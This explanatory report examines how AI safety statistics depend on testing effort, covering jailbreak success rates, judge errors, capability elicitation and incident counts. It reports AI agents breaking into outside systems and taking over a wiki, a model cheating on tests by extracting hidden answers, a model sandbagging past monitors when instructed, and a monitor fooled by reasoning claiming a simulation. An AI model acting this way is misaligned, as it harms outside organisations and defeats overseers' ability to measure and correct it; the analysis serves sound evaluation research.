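Repeated attempts matter most when many requests each have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) sampled 49 answers to each of 100 requests under each of 49 model settings. When they counted one answer per request, the rate of harmful answers stayed near 20% under all but the most extreme settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings made the answers more varied. With more variety, many requests became less likely to get a harmful answer on a given try, but more requests went from almost no chance of getting one to a small chance.

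To convert a ten-attempt rate into a one-attempt rate, an analyst therefore needs the result of each attempt at each request, not just the average.

### How many requests a clean result needs

Using fewer test requests, unlike making fewer attempts, does not change the expected attack success rate if the developer picks the requests at random. A random sample of 520 requests from a set of 5,000 gives a less precise estimate than the full set, just as a smaller blood lead survey would.

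A target of zero harmful outputs, however, is much easier to meet with fewer test requests. A model that produces harmful output on 0.1% of requests has a 0.7% chance of producing none in a test of 5,000 requests and a 59% chance in a test of 520.

AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how far a clean result on that many requests should change someone's mind. It uses a *likelihood ratio*, which here means the probability of the result if the model is riskier, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is safer. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence that the model is safer.

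If the riskier model's harm rate is 0.1%, it has a 59.4% chance of a clean result, while a model with half that rate has a 77.1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 59.4 ÷ 77.1, or 0.77. Someone who thought the two possibilities equally likely before seeing a clean result should lower the probability of the riskier one only from 50% to 44%.

The same kind of test is far more informative about common harms. If the two possible rates are 1% and 0.5%, the chances of a clean result on 458 requests are about 1% and 10%. A clean result therefore changes the odds tenfold and lowers the probability of the riskier model from 50% to 9%. Evidence of the same strength would take 4,602 clean requests for rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and 46,049 for rates of 0.01% and 0.005%.

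Comparing two versions of a model takes even more testing. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,679 requests for each version. With AdvBench's 520 requests, the chance is 23%. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

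Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company, but the formulas are simple enough for anyone to check. The harm rates are less certain because Kaur assumed them rather than measuring them in particular models. By the rule of three, a clean result on 520 requests rules out a harm rate above about 0.6%, but only for the kinds of request in the test. Users may ask for quite different things.

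The requests in a benchmark are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the next, so a clean result is even weaker evidence of safety. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of requests by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of requests in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a group. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 520 requests provide about as much information as 274 independent ones. With groups of 25 and the same correlation, they provide about as much as 153.

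Kaur also shows how an incomplete report can leave the rate unclear. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 requests, with five answers to each, and reported that four requests, or 1.2%, had produced a harmful answer. The share of answers that were harmful could be anywhere from 0.24%, if one of the five answers to each of those four requests was harmful, to 1.2%, if all five were. A later report of 0.24% of answers could look like an 80% improvement on the 1.2% of requests.

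### When two rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if the rates estimate comparable quantities and each rate measures its quantity accurately.

One published comparison of two attack methods did not measure comparable quantities. Its authors reported a success rate of 89% for their own method and 31% for a rival, but their method had 392 answers to choose from for each request and the rival had one. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues liken this to comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another.

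Changing how many attempts each attack method gets and how it uses them can reverse a ranking. In one experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, a method that had led another by 32 percentage points trailed it by 50 points after such a change.

An attack success rate is accurate only if the test requests are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests and found one that asked how subscriptions to adult websites work. Of the ten requests about politics, complying with only one would clearly have violated OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were acceptable. Removing acceptable requests would probably lower the attack success rate and make it more accurate, just as the toxin test gave a lower and more accurate count of *C. difficile* infections.

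### What a different judge can change

Accurate measurement also requires a reliable judge. Nguyen and colleagues tried three automated judges on their experiment with 100 answers to each request.

| Judge | Requests with a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| Counts any answer without a listed phrase of refusal | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| AI model that scores whether the answer is specific and convincing | 50% |

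Switching from the phrase-matching judge to the AI judge would halve the attack success rate without any change in the model being tested. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth. One researcher's informal reading gave 42%, and some answers that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent. In another experiment, one family of attacks scored 96% with the phrase-matching judge and 2.7% with the AI judge. In 31 of 50 answers that the researchers read, the model had only restated the request.

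A judge's mistakes also build up over repeated attempts. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers will wrongly flag a perfectly safe model on about 10% of requests with ten attempts each, and on 63% with 100. Making fewer attempts would then remove many false alarms as well as some real failures.

Using the same judge doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because it may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both produce harmful output half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet its labels give one system an attack success rate of 46% and the other 60%.

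Their figures imply the following error rates:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers that the judge catches | 76% | 90% |
| Safe answers that the judge wrongly flags | 16% | 30% |
| Measured attack success rate | 46% | 60% |
| True attack success rate | 50% | 50% |

If System A replaced System B, the developer could report a 23% reduction even though System A was no safer. To prevent this, someone has to check a sample of the judge's decisions separately for each model.

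### The grades in AILuminate

MLCommons, a nonprofit that develops tests for AI, runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate. It grades chatbots by the share of their responses that violate its standard.

| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Excellent | no more than 0.1% |
| Very Good | no more than half the reference system's rate |
| Good | between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate |
| Fair | from 1.5 to less than 3 times the reference rate |
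| Poor | at least 3 times the reference rate |

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download and uses the higher of their violation rates as the reference rate. As small models improve, this rate falls and the standard becomes stricter. A chatbot with 0.8% violating responses would rate Very Good against a reference rate of 2%, but only Fair if the reference rate fell to 0.5%.

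An official test uses 12,000 private prompts, according to MLCommons. Each exchange consists of one prompt and one response, so the test doesn't measure what a persistent user could obtain. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert who adapted to a particular model would get substantially more violations.

The judge is a panel of AI models. MLCommons keeps the exact models secret because a developer who knew them could use them to filter a chatbot's answers, and the chatbot could then get a perfect score without being perfectly safe. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether a change in the panel has altered the grades.

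Ghosh and colleagues say that the judging panel's errors are the largest source of uncertainty they have observed, and that the margin of error can span more than one grade. They designed the panel to miss few violations, so it wrongly flags many safe responses. These false flags partly cancel out in the grades from Poor to Very Good, because the same panel judges the reference models.

The judge's errors don't cancel out for the Excellent grade, which has a fixed limit of 12 violations in 12,000 responses. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.2% of safe responses, even a perfectly safe chatbot would receive about 24 violations and miss the grade. False positives can also push reported disease cases over a fixed limit when the true number is below it.

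MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists results for 15 systems, mostly from 2024. None was rated Excellent, four were Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. Mistral Large rose from Fair to Good when its developer's filter screened the answers, so its rating improved because the product changed, not because the test was weaker.

### OpenAI's reductions for sensitive conversations

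In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an update to ChatGPT had reduced unsatisfactory responses in conversations about mental health by 65% to 80%. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports results from real conversations, automated tests and clinicians' ratings. The table shows the automated scores as reductions in unsatisfactory responses.

| | Real conversations, compared with the August version of GPT-5 | Automated tests, compared with the previous GPT-5 | Clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT-4o |
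|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 80% | 94% | 42% |

The clinicians compared the update with an older model, so their figures don't directly contradict the others. But a company free to choose any figure in this table could claim a reduction anywhere between 39% and 94%.

OpenAI reports that each automated test used more than 1,000 difficult conversations and that AI models graded these tests. Clinicians rated between 507 and 677 responses in each area and agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. But OpenAI doesn't give a sample size for real conversations or say how many answers it drew for each test conversation.

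The estimates from real conversations also depend on how OpenAI finds the sensitive ones. It estimates that only 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and warns that small differences in measurement can significantly change the reported numbers. Suppose a detection system finds 1,000 difficult conversations, of which 100 get a bad response. If a broader system adds 1,000 milder ones, of which 10 get a bad response, the rate of bad responses falls from 10% to 5.5%, even though ChatGPT responds as before. OpenAI doesn't report such a change, but it says future measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones."

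The automated tests have a different weakness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built them around cases that its existing models handled badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 100 of the same 1,000 conversations, but only 40 of those conversations are failed by both. On a test made up of the old model's 100 failures, the new model fails 40 times and appears 60% better, although both are equally safe overall.

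The update probably improved ChatGPT's responses, since all three methods showed fewer bad ones. On two older tests for self-harm, unsafe responses fell by 44% and 47%, less than the headline figures but still substantial.

Nothing in the accounts from MLCommons or OpenAI indicates that either organization got good results by testing less. MLCommons applies the same benchmark to every system it grades, and OpenAI ran the same automated tests on both versions of GPT-5. OpenAI's announcement also doesn't mention a target set in advance, so its percentages are claims of progress rather than evidence that it met a target.

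### Testing the old model again

AI developers can often run a new test on a model they saved years earlier, whereas epidemiologists can't go back to 2022 and count that year's Lyme patients under a rule written in 2035.

In October 2025, OpenAI ran its new tests for mental health and emotional reliance on the August version of GPT-5, which it had released before the tests existed. This gave it a baseline that it would otherwise have lacked. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% in the August version to 92.6% in the October version for mental health, and from 50.7% to 97.6% for emotional reliance.

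In the earlier example, the developer could repeat the January test with one attempt per request. The old result would drop from 7.7% to about 0.8%, and the 90% reduction would disappear. The county could make a similar comparison by running its old and new laboratory tests on the same samples, but unlike the developer, it would have to plan this in advance.

If only the judge has changed, the developer doesn't need the old model, because both judges can score the same saved answers. But this requires complete records, and Chouldechova and colleagues found existing records so incomplete that they had to run new experiments for their case study.

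A rerun is possible only while the old model is available. Anyone can keep a copy of a model that its developer has released for download. If a model runs only on its developer's computers, outsiders can test it only while the developer offers access. The tester also has to restore the old instructions and safety filters, since these can change the results as much as the model itself. MLCommons requires developers who advertise a grade to keep the system prompt, model and safety features as they were in the test.

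Leaked test items are harder to deal with. If a benchmark's requests appear on the internet, they may end up in later models' training data. A new model could then learn to refuse those particular requests without becoming safer on others. Rerunning the old model would not reveal this, because it finished training before the leak. Ulurmak and Kurban, who surveyed 373 studies, report that leaked items can make models appear to handle new cases better than they do.

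AILuminate keeps 12,000 prompts secret, which helps, but MLCommons has to send them to the developer's computers when it tests a model that runs there. Ghosh and colleagues list this among the ways a benchmark can become unreliable. They also require developers to label results from retired versions of AILuminate as obsolete.

A more reliable comparison uses new requests, written after both models finished training, and gives each model the same number of attempts. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend setting the number of attempts in advance and recording the exact versions of the test and model behind each result.

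## Does "no dangerous capability found" depend on how hard testers tried?

Safety benchmarks measure how often an AI model gives help that it should refuse. Developers also test how dangerous that help could be, for example in making a biological weapon or breaking into a company's network. Their safety policies set *capability limits*, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's policy has two, called High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help creating a known severe threat, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one.

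Safeguards cost money and can make a product less useful. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it at first reserved the most advanced cybersecurity work for a group of testers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two forms of one model, with extra biology and cybersecurity safeguards on the form for general use.

A developer can skip such safety measures if its model scores below the limit. But a low score can come from a weak test as easily as from a weak model, just as a town that tests few patients can stay below a fixed number of recorded infections.

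*Elicitation* is the work testers do to bring out what a model can do, such as improving the instructions, supplying tools, allowing more computing time or training the model further. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails may still have it, because other testers or methods might bring it out. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore calls its test results "a lower bound on potential capabilities."

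Scores can also be too high. Astra got full marks on a test of 41 known flaws in a browser's code, but OpenAI suspects that some of the answers were in Astra's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then succeeded with a different published flaw that it recalled.

### Computing budgets and a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI limits how much a model can do by limiting its *tokens*, the short pieces of text it reads and writes.

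In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview an average of 22, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and its average was still rising at the token limit. A later version took over the network in 6 of 10.

But AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. If AISI had stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded no successful takeovers. The table shows how larger budgets changed this and other results.

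| Test | Smaller budget | Larger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover of the simulated network | below 30 million tokens: no model succeeds | up to 100 million: Mythos Preview succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Length of cyber task that leading models can do | 2.5 million: about 2 hours | 50 million: about 14 hours |
| The same, for one recent model | 2.5 million: about 40 minutes | 50 million: about 4 hours |
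| Software engineering tasks | 1 million | 10 million: performance about 25% higher |
| Health questions | usual budget | no further gain |

Task lengths are the times human experts would need, and "can do" means the model succeeds 80% of the time. The 14-hour figure is rough because the longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours and only six take eight hours or more.

A low token budget affects long tasks most. AISI found that a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's work and billions on a week's work. A small budget therefore cuts off the long, complicated tasks that capability limits mostly concern. Extra computing doesn't always help, as the health questions show. AISI thinks it helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

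AISI uses a cap of 2.5 million tokens to track progress over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this cap understates what models can do, but the cap keeps results comparable from one model to the next. A disease count can likewise show a trend if health services always detect the same share of cases.

The comparison with disease fails because newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones do. AISI and Irregular, a security company, both found this in cyber tests. At 50 million tokens, the trend in measured ability over the past year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million. The share of each model's ability that the test revealed therefore varied even when the budget was the same.

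Testers don't need an unlimited budget, however. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found that extra computing brought diminishing returns and that performance eventually leveled off for models from every period it examined. Testers who reach this plateau have probably found most of what their method can find.

### How the scoring rule changes the result

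The scoring rule can matter as much as the budget. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model OpenAI released before Astra, on software tasks. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task did not allow. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

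| How METR scored attempts with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three are for the same model on the same tests. If a safety policy had set a limit at 100 hours, whether the model crossed it would have depended on the scoring rule.

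METR considers none of these estimates robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removes all the data for several of the longest tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with completing tasks when it only found the answers, though breaking into a test is itself a skill that a cybersecurity limit should take into account.

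METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical limit for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

Refusals create a similar problem. If a model declines to answer a question about dangerous biology, the testers don't learn whether it knew the answer. OpenAI reports its biology scores both unadjusted and with every refusal counted as a success. The table shows the thresholds OpenAI uses as guides to the High limit, which are based on how well human experts did.

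| Biology test | Astra's original score | Refusals counted as successes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology experiments | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Published laboratory protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Practical knowledge rarely written down | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Unpublished laboratory protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

Astra scored above the threshold on two tests before the scores were adjusted and on three afterward. OpenAI used the adjusted scores and treated Astra as High. The adjustment probably overstates Astra's knowledge, since some of the answers it refused to give would have been wrong, but it prevents a model from being judged harmless just because it refused to answer.

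### When a model can tell that it is being tested

An AI model, unlike a blood sample, may act differently when it is being tested. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Deliberate underperformance*, also called sandbagging, means that a model intentionally does worse on a test than it could.

OpenAI measured evaluation awareness using 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to AI models. It cut each conversation short and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write the next turn, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor then checked each model's written reasoning for misbehavior.

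Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehavior than Sol (34 against 73). When OpenAI removed the tasks in which either model expressed awareness, the difference rose to about 57%. It should have shrunk if Astra had behaved better only because it recognized the test.

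That is fairly good evidence that expressed awareness did not cause the improvement. But the monitor could detect awareness only if the model put it in writing, and a model may be able to tell tests from real use without mentioning it. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both whether models are able to make this distinction and whether they tend to.

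Other testers found more awareness in more artificial settings. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put Astra through six simulated environments and found expressed awareness in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. In one task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo still judged that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra either way, because of this awareness and because it had only three days to test.

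Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits. Astra often considered that the targets might be fake, but AISI could not tell how much this explained the attacks.

To study underperformance, OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on tests without getting caught. Astra did so in ways that escaped monitors designed to catch this behavior. A related experiment suggests this was possible because Astra can control what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI gave models exam questions along with an instruction about their written reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or thinking about something unrelated. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol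 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 1.7%. In one example, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered a history question correctly.

These experiments show that Astra can hide underperformance when told to, not that it does so on its own. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide long chains of necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. This may limit what the model could do secretly, but deliberately giving a wrong answer takes very little reasoning.

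Even a small chance that a model underperforms on purpose limits how much testers can learn from its failures. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability succeeds in 30% of attempts at a task. It would fail ten independent attempts only 3% of the time, so ten failures would be strong evidence that a model lacks the ability. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that a capable model would recognize the test and fail every attempt on purpose. The chance of ten failures rises to 13%, and even with a thousand attempts, the chance that all of them fail would not drop below 10%. Kaur makes the general point that if a model adopts a single strategy once it detects a test, that strategy limits how much testers can learn from any number of further tests.

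### The limit that Astra crossed

Testing does not always rule out dangerous capabilities. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. By Astra's launch in September, OpenAI had concluded that the model met the Critical limit, the first of its models to do so.

In the testing behind this conclusion, OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and up to 64 subordinate AI agents, and barred its human experts from offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack on a version that lacked some of the browser's protections, so a tester who stopped after one day would have recorded that Astra had failed. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

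OpenAI applied the stricter classification to Astra, although it could have emphasized a more comforting result. In Irregular's tests, Astra made no successful attack on a fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Overall, it solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

This is good evidence that a developer with a commercial interest in a low result will sometimes report a high one. It doesn't show that developers would do the same if crossing a limit meant canceling a product. OpenAI still released Astra, with stronger safeguards, and a reputation for powerful models can attract customers.

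Test results are harder for outsiders to judge when a model is close to a limit. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below the company's limit for help with novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." If a model is that close to a limit, a modest improvement in elicitation could change the conclusion.

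### What would make a negative result convincing

Developers could commit to a minimum testing effort, as the county did for its stool samples. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by raising the number of tokens until the hardest task a model can solve stops changing. It also recommends publishing results as a curve across budgets, so readers can see whether scores were still rising when the test ended.

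A large budget can still be badly spent. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in *Claude Opus 5* to Anthropic's reliance on experiments that Opus 5 failed partly through its own delays. In one, it wasted eight hours of a 24-hour study costing $10,000. He argued that a smart user would have stepped in, and that testers should measure what such a user could achieve with the model. OpenAI's browser test rightly excluded human help because it measured what Astra could do alone. But to test a limit on how much a model adds to an expert's abilities, testers need to let the expert help.

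Testers can check their methods on a reference model known to have the capability. If they fail to find it there, failing to find it in a new model is weak evidence that the new model lacks it. Polio programs similarly require health workers to find cases of paralysis from other causes, as a check that they would detect polio.

Kaur calculates how much this could matter. Suppose a method succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. For harms that occur in only 0.1% of requests, a benchmark would need thousands of requests with no harmful response to provide equally strong evidence. But if the method succeeds against 90% of both kinds of model, its failure provides no evidence about which kind is being tested. Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and testers would need reference models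 to measure the real ones.

For a new kind of danger, such a model may not exist. A developer could train one to have the ability and hide it, then see whether testers can uncover it. But a model trained to underperform may be easier to catch than one that learned to do so by itself.

Anthropic uses reference models differently, comparing new models with stronger ones. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the company's limit for automated AI research because it scored lower than Mythos 5 on every automated test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5. These comparisons save work, but if testers underestimated the stronger model, they may have underestimated the weaker one too.

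Independent testers have less reason to want a low result, but they depend on developers for access. OpenAI gave METR both the final GPT-5.6 Sol and a version without the usual refusals, and let it read the model's raw reasoning. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result. But because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, METR warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

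A safety margin would allow for whatever testers miss. If a model can do 2-hour tasks when tested on a small budget but 14-hour tasks on a larger one, the small-budget test understates its ability sevenfold. A developer that set its limit at 10 hours and tested only on the small budget would therefore have to require a result below about 1.4 hours.

OpenAI's four current tests for the Critical limit in biology show how large such margins are in practice. Astra came closest on a test of predicting which altered virus shells will assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. Its best scores on two others were 33% and 40% below the threshold, and it also missed the threshold on the fourth, which uses a different scale. A version trained not to refuse did slightly better on some tests and worse on another, so refusals probably didn't lower the scores much. OpenAI calls the thresholds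 preliminary and set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

The widest apparent margin came from a test that OpenAI is retiring. Astra scored 0% at identifying which of several proteins would bind to a target, and the threshold was 30%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6%. Astra is unlikely to have been worse at biology than its predecessor, so its zero probably reflects the test more than the model's ability.

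## Do counts of AI incidents measure danger or the effort of looking?

An incident count records what AI systems have done, such as breaking into a company's network or driving a car into a cyclist, while a capability test shows what a model could do. Like a disease count, an incident count includes only the events that somebody notices and writes down, even though it may seem the more direct measure of danger.

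### Three kinds of count

| Kind of count | How an event enters | What could lower the count without fewer incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Public databases | A journalist covers the event, and a volunteer or a computer program adds the article | Less press interest, fewer volunteers |
| Reports required by law | A company learns of an event that fits the legal definition and files a report | A narrower definition, less searching by companies |
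| Developers' own logs | Staff or software find the event in the record of what a model did | Fewer logs checked, a less sensitive monitor |

Anyone can submit news articles to the AI Incident Database, a public collection. Its editors decide which articles describe an incident and group those about the same event. Stanford University's annual AI Index takes its yearly incident totals from the database. The 2026 edition gives 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 for 2024.

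The 2024 edition warned that earlier incidents may be underreported because tracking improves as awareness grows. Totals for past years can also grow as people submit older events. That edition listed 123 incidents for 2023, but the next edition reported a 56% rise to 233 in 2024, which implies that the 2023 total had grown to about 149. Comparing 233 with the older figure of 123 would give a rise of 89%.

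The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that relies more on software. One entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), has a summary written by AI. It is dated September 1 but describes events from April to July, so an analyst who counted entries by date would put those events in the wrong month.

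### Who noticed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's *agents*, AI programs that carry out long tasks largely on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert followed on July 19, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged that some earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

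OpenAI's public admission on July 21 prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and by the next day had found three incidents in which Claude gained unauthorized access to an outside organization's systems. The earliest was from April. Anthropic was able to contact two of the three organizations, and neither had noticed the access.

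The review had missed a set of runs. Anthropic came across them in August while gathering records for METR, which was to investigate the incidents, and found a fourth incident among them. The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* dates the disclosure to September 9 and the incident to January.

The Hugging Face attack also led OpenAI to review its models' past activity. In August the company learned that on June 18 one of its agents had opened non-public files on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10, twelve weeks after the access, and that it found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*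 (2026) reports that the government's systems had not detected the access and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would examine why. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologized for the access and for its handling of the response.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Claude incident | January | Anthropic, in August | September 9 |
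| First three Claude incidents | From April | Anthropic, in July | July 30 |
| Medicare files | June 18 | OpenAI, in August | September 24 |
| Hugging Face attack | July | Hugging Face, in July | July 16 |

These events began in January, but a chart of them by disclosure date would show nothing in the first half of the year and then a sudden rise. That rise is therefore poor evidence that AI systems became more dangerous that summer, although they may have. Much of it came from a single discovery that made other people look, just as doctors order more tests when an outbreak is in the news. The Australian government and at least two of the organizations in Anthropic's review failed to notice the attacks on them. If Hugging Face had also missed the attack on it, the other events might have gone uncounted for much longer.

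### Noticed but not reported

An AI incident can be discovered and still go unreported. On September 4, outside researchers published an account of OpenAI agents that had taken over a little-used German wiki and written about 17,000 to 18,000 posts there. The wiki's moderators had begun deleting the agents' pages in June. Fortune (2026) reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. The researchers took this as a sign that OpenAI staff had found out and shut the agents down. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

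Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* quotes the company as saying that AI developers "do not yet have a clear standard for how to report misalignment," which means a model acting against its developer's intentions. On September 16, OpenAI set out a voluntary standard in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and published six reports on behavior from the previous six months. The framework should make more events public. But a developer can change a reporting rule it wrote itself, so a later fall from six reports to three could result from a change in either the models or the rule.

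Even with full disclosure, the total depends on what the developer counts as one incident. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six test runs, because four runs attacked the same company. The fourth incident brings the total to either four incidents or seven runs. Neither figure includes an episode that AISI reported from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic also left out cases in which models exploited faults in a test's isolation without compromising any outside system.

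### What happens when a developer checks more of its logs

*Monitoring coverage* is the share of an AI system's activity that a person or program checks. Suppose a developer's models cause 50 incidents a year, spread evenly across their activity, and a monitor recognizes every incident it sees. If the developer checks 20% of the activity one year and all of it the next, it finds 10 incidents the first year and 50 the second. The count rises fivefold, although the models are no more dangerous.

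If the developer also made its models safer, so that they caused only 30 incidents, the count would still triple from 10 to 30. A developer that started with full coverage could halve its count by checking only half of its logs.

The effect is smaller if the developer checks the riskiest activity first. If the first 20% contained 30 of the 50 incidents, full coverage would raise the count by only two-thirds. But a developer can misjudge which activity is riskiest. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had expanded its monitoring of internal AI use but had overlooked tests of its models, especially tests in environments built by outside partners. The company had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but generally ran automated checks on only a sample of the records afterward. All four incidents occurred in tests built by one outside partner.

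After the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million records, about 3,400 times as many as in its first review. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is reassuring because a much larger search could have found many more. Finding the known incidents again was also a simple check that the search worked, although software can find a known kind of incident more easily than an unfamiliar one.

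A monitor can check every record and still miss an incident. Anthropic tested a set of new monitors on the incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Claude Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. A different set of monitors, designed to block actions as they happen, caught this behavior reliably. If later models write more persuasive explanations, the first kind of monitor could find fewer incidents each year even if it checks every record.

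Random sampling works well for measuring blood lead but would be of little use for counting AI incidents. If Anthropic had drawn 141,000 records at random from the 481 million, it would almost certainly have found none of the incidents. Developers have to search where they expect incidents, so their counts depend on how well they guess where to look.

### Crash reports for automated vehicles

American regulators have more experience counting incidents for automated vehicles than for other AI systems. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes involving two kinds of technology. *Automated driving systems*, such as those in Waymo's robotaxis, drive without a person watching the road. *Driver assistance* steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must stay alert. The order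 covers a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

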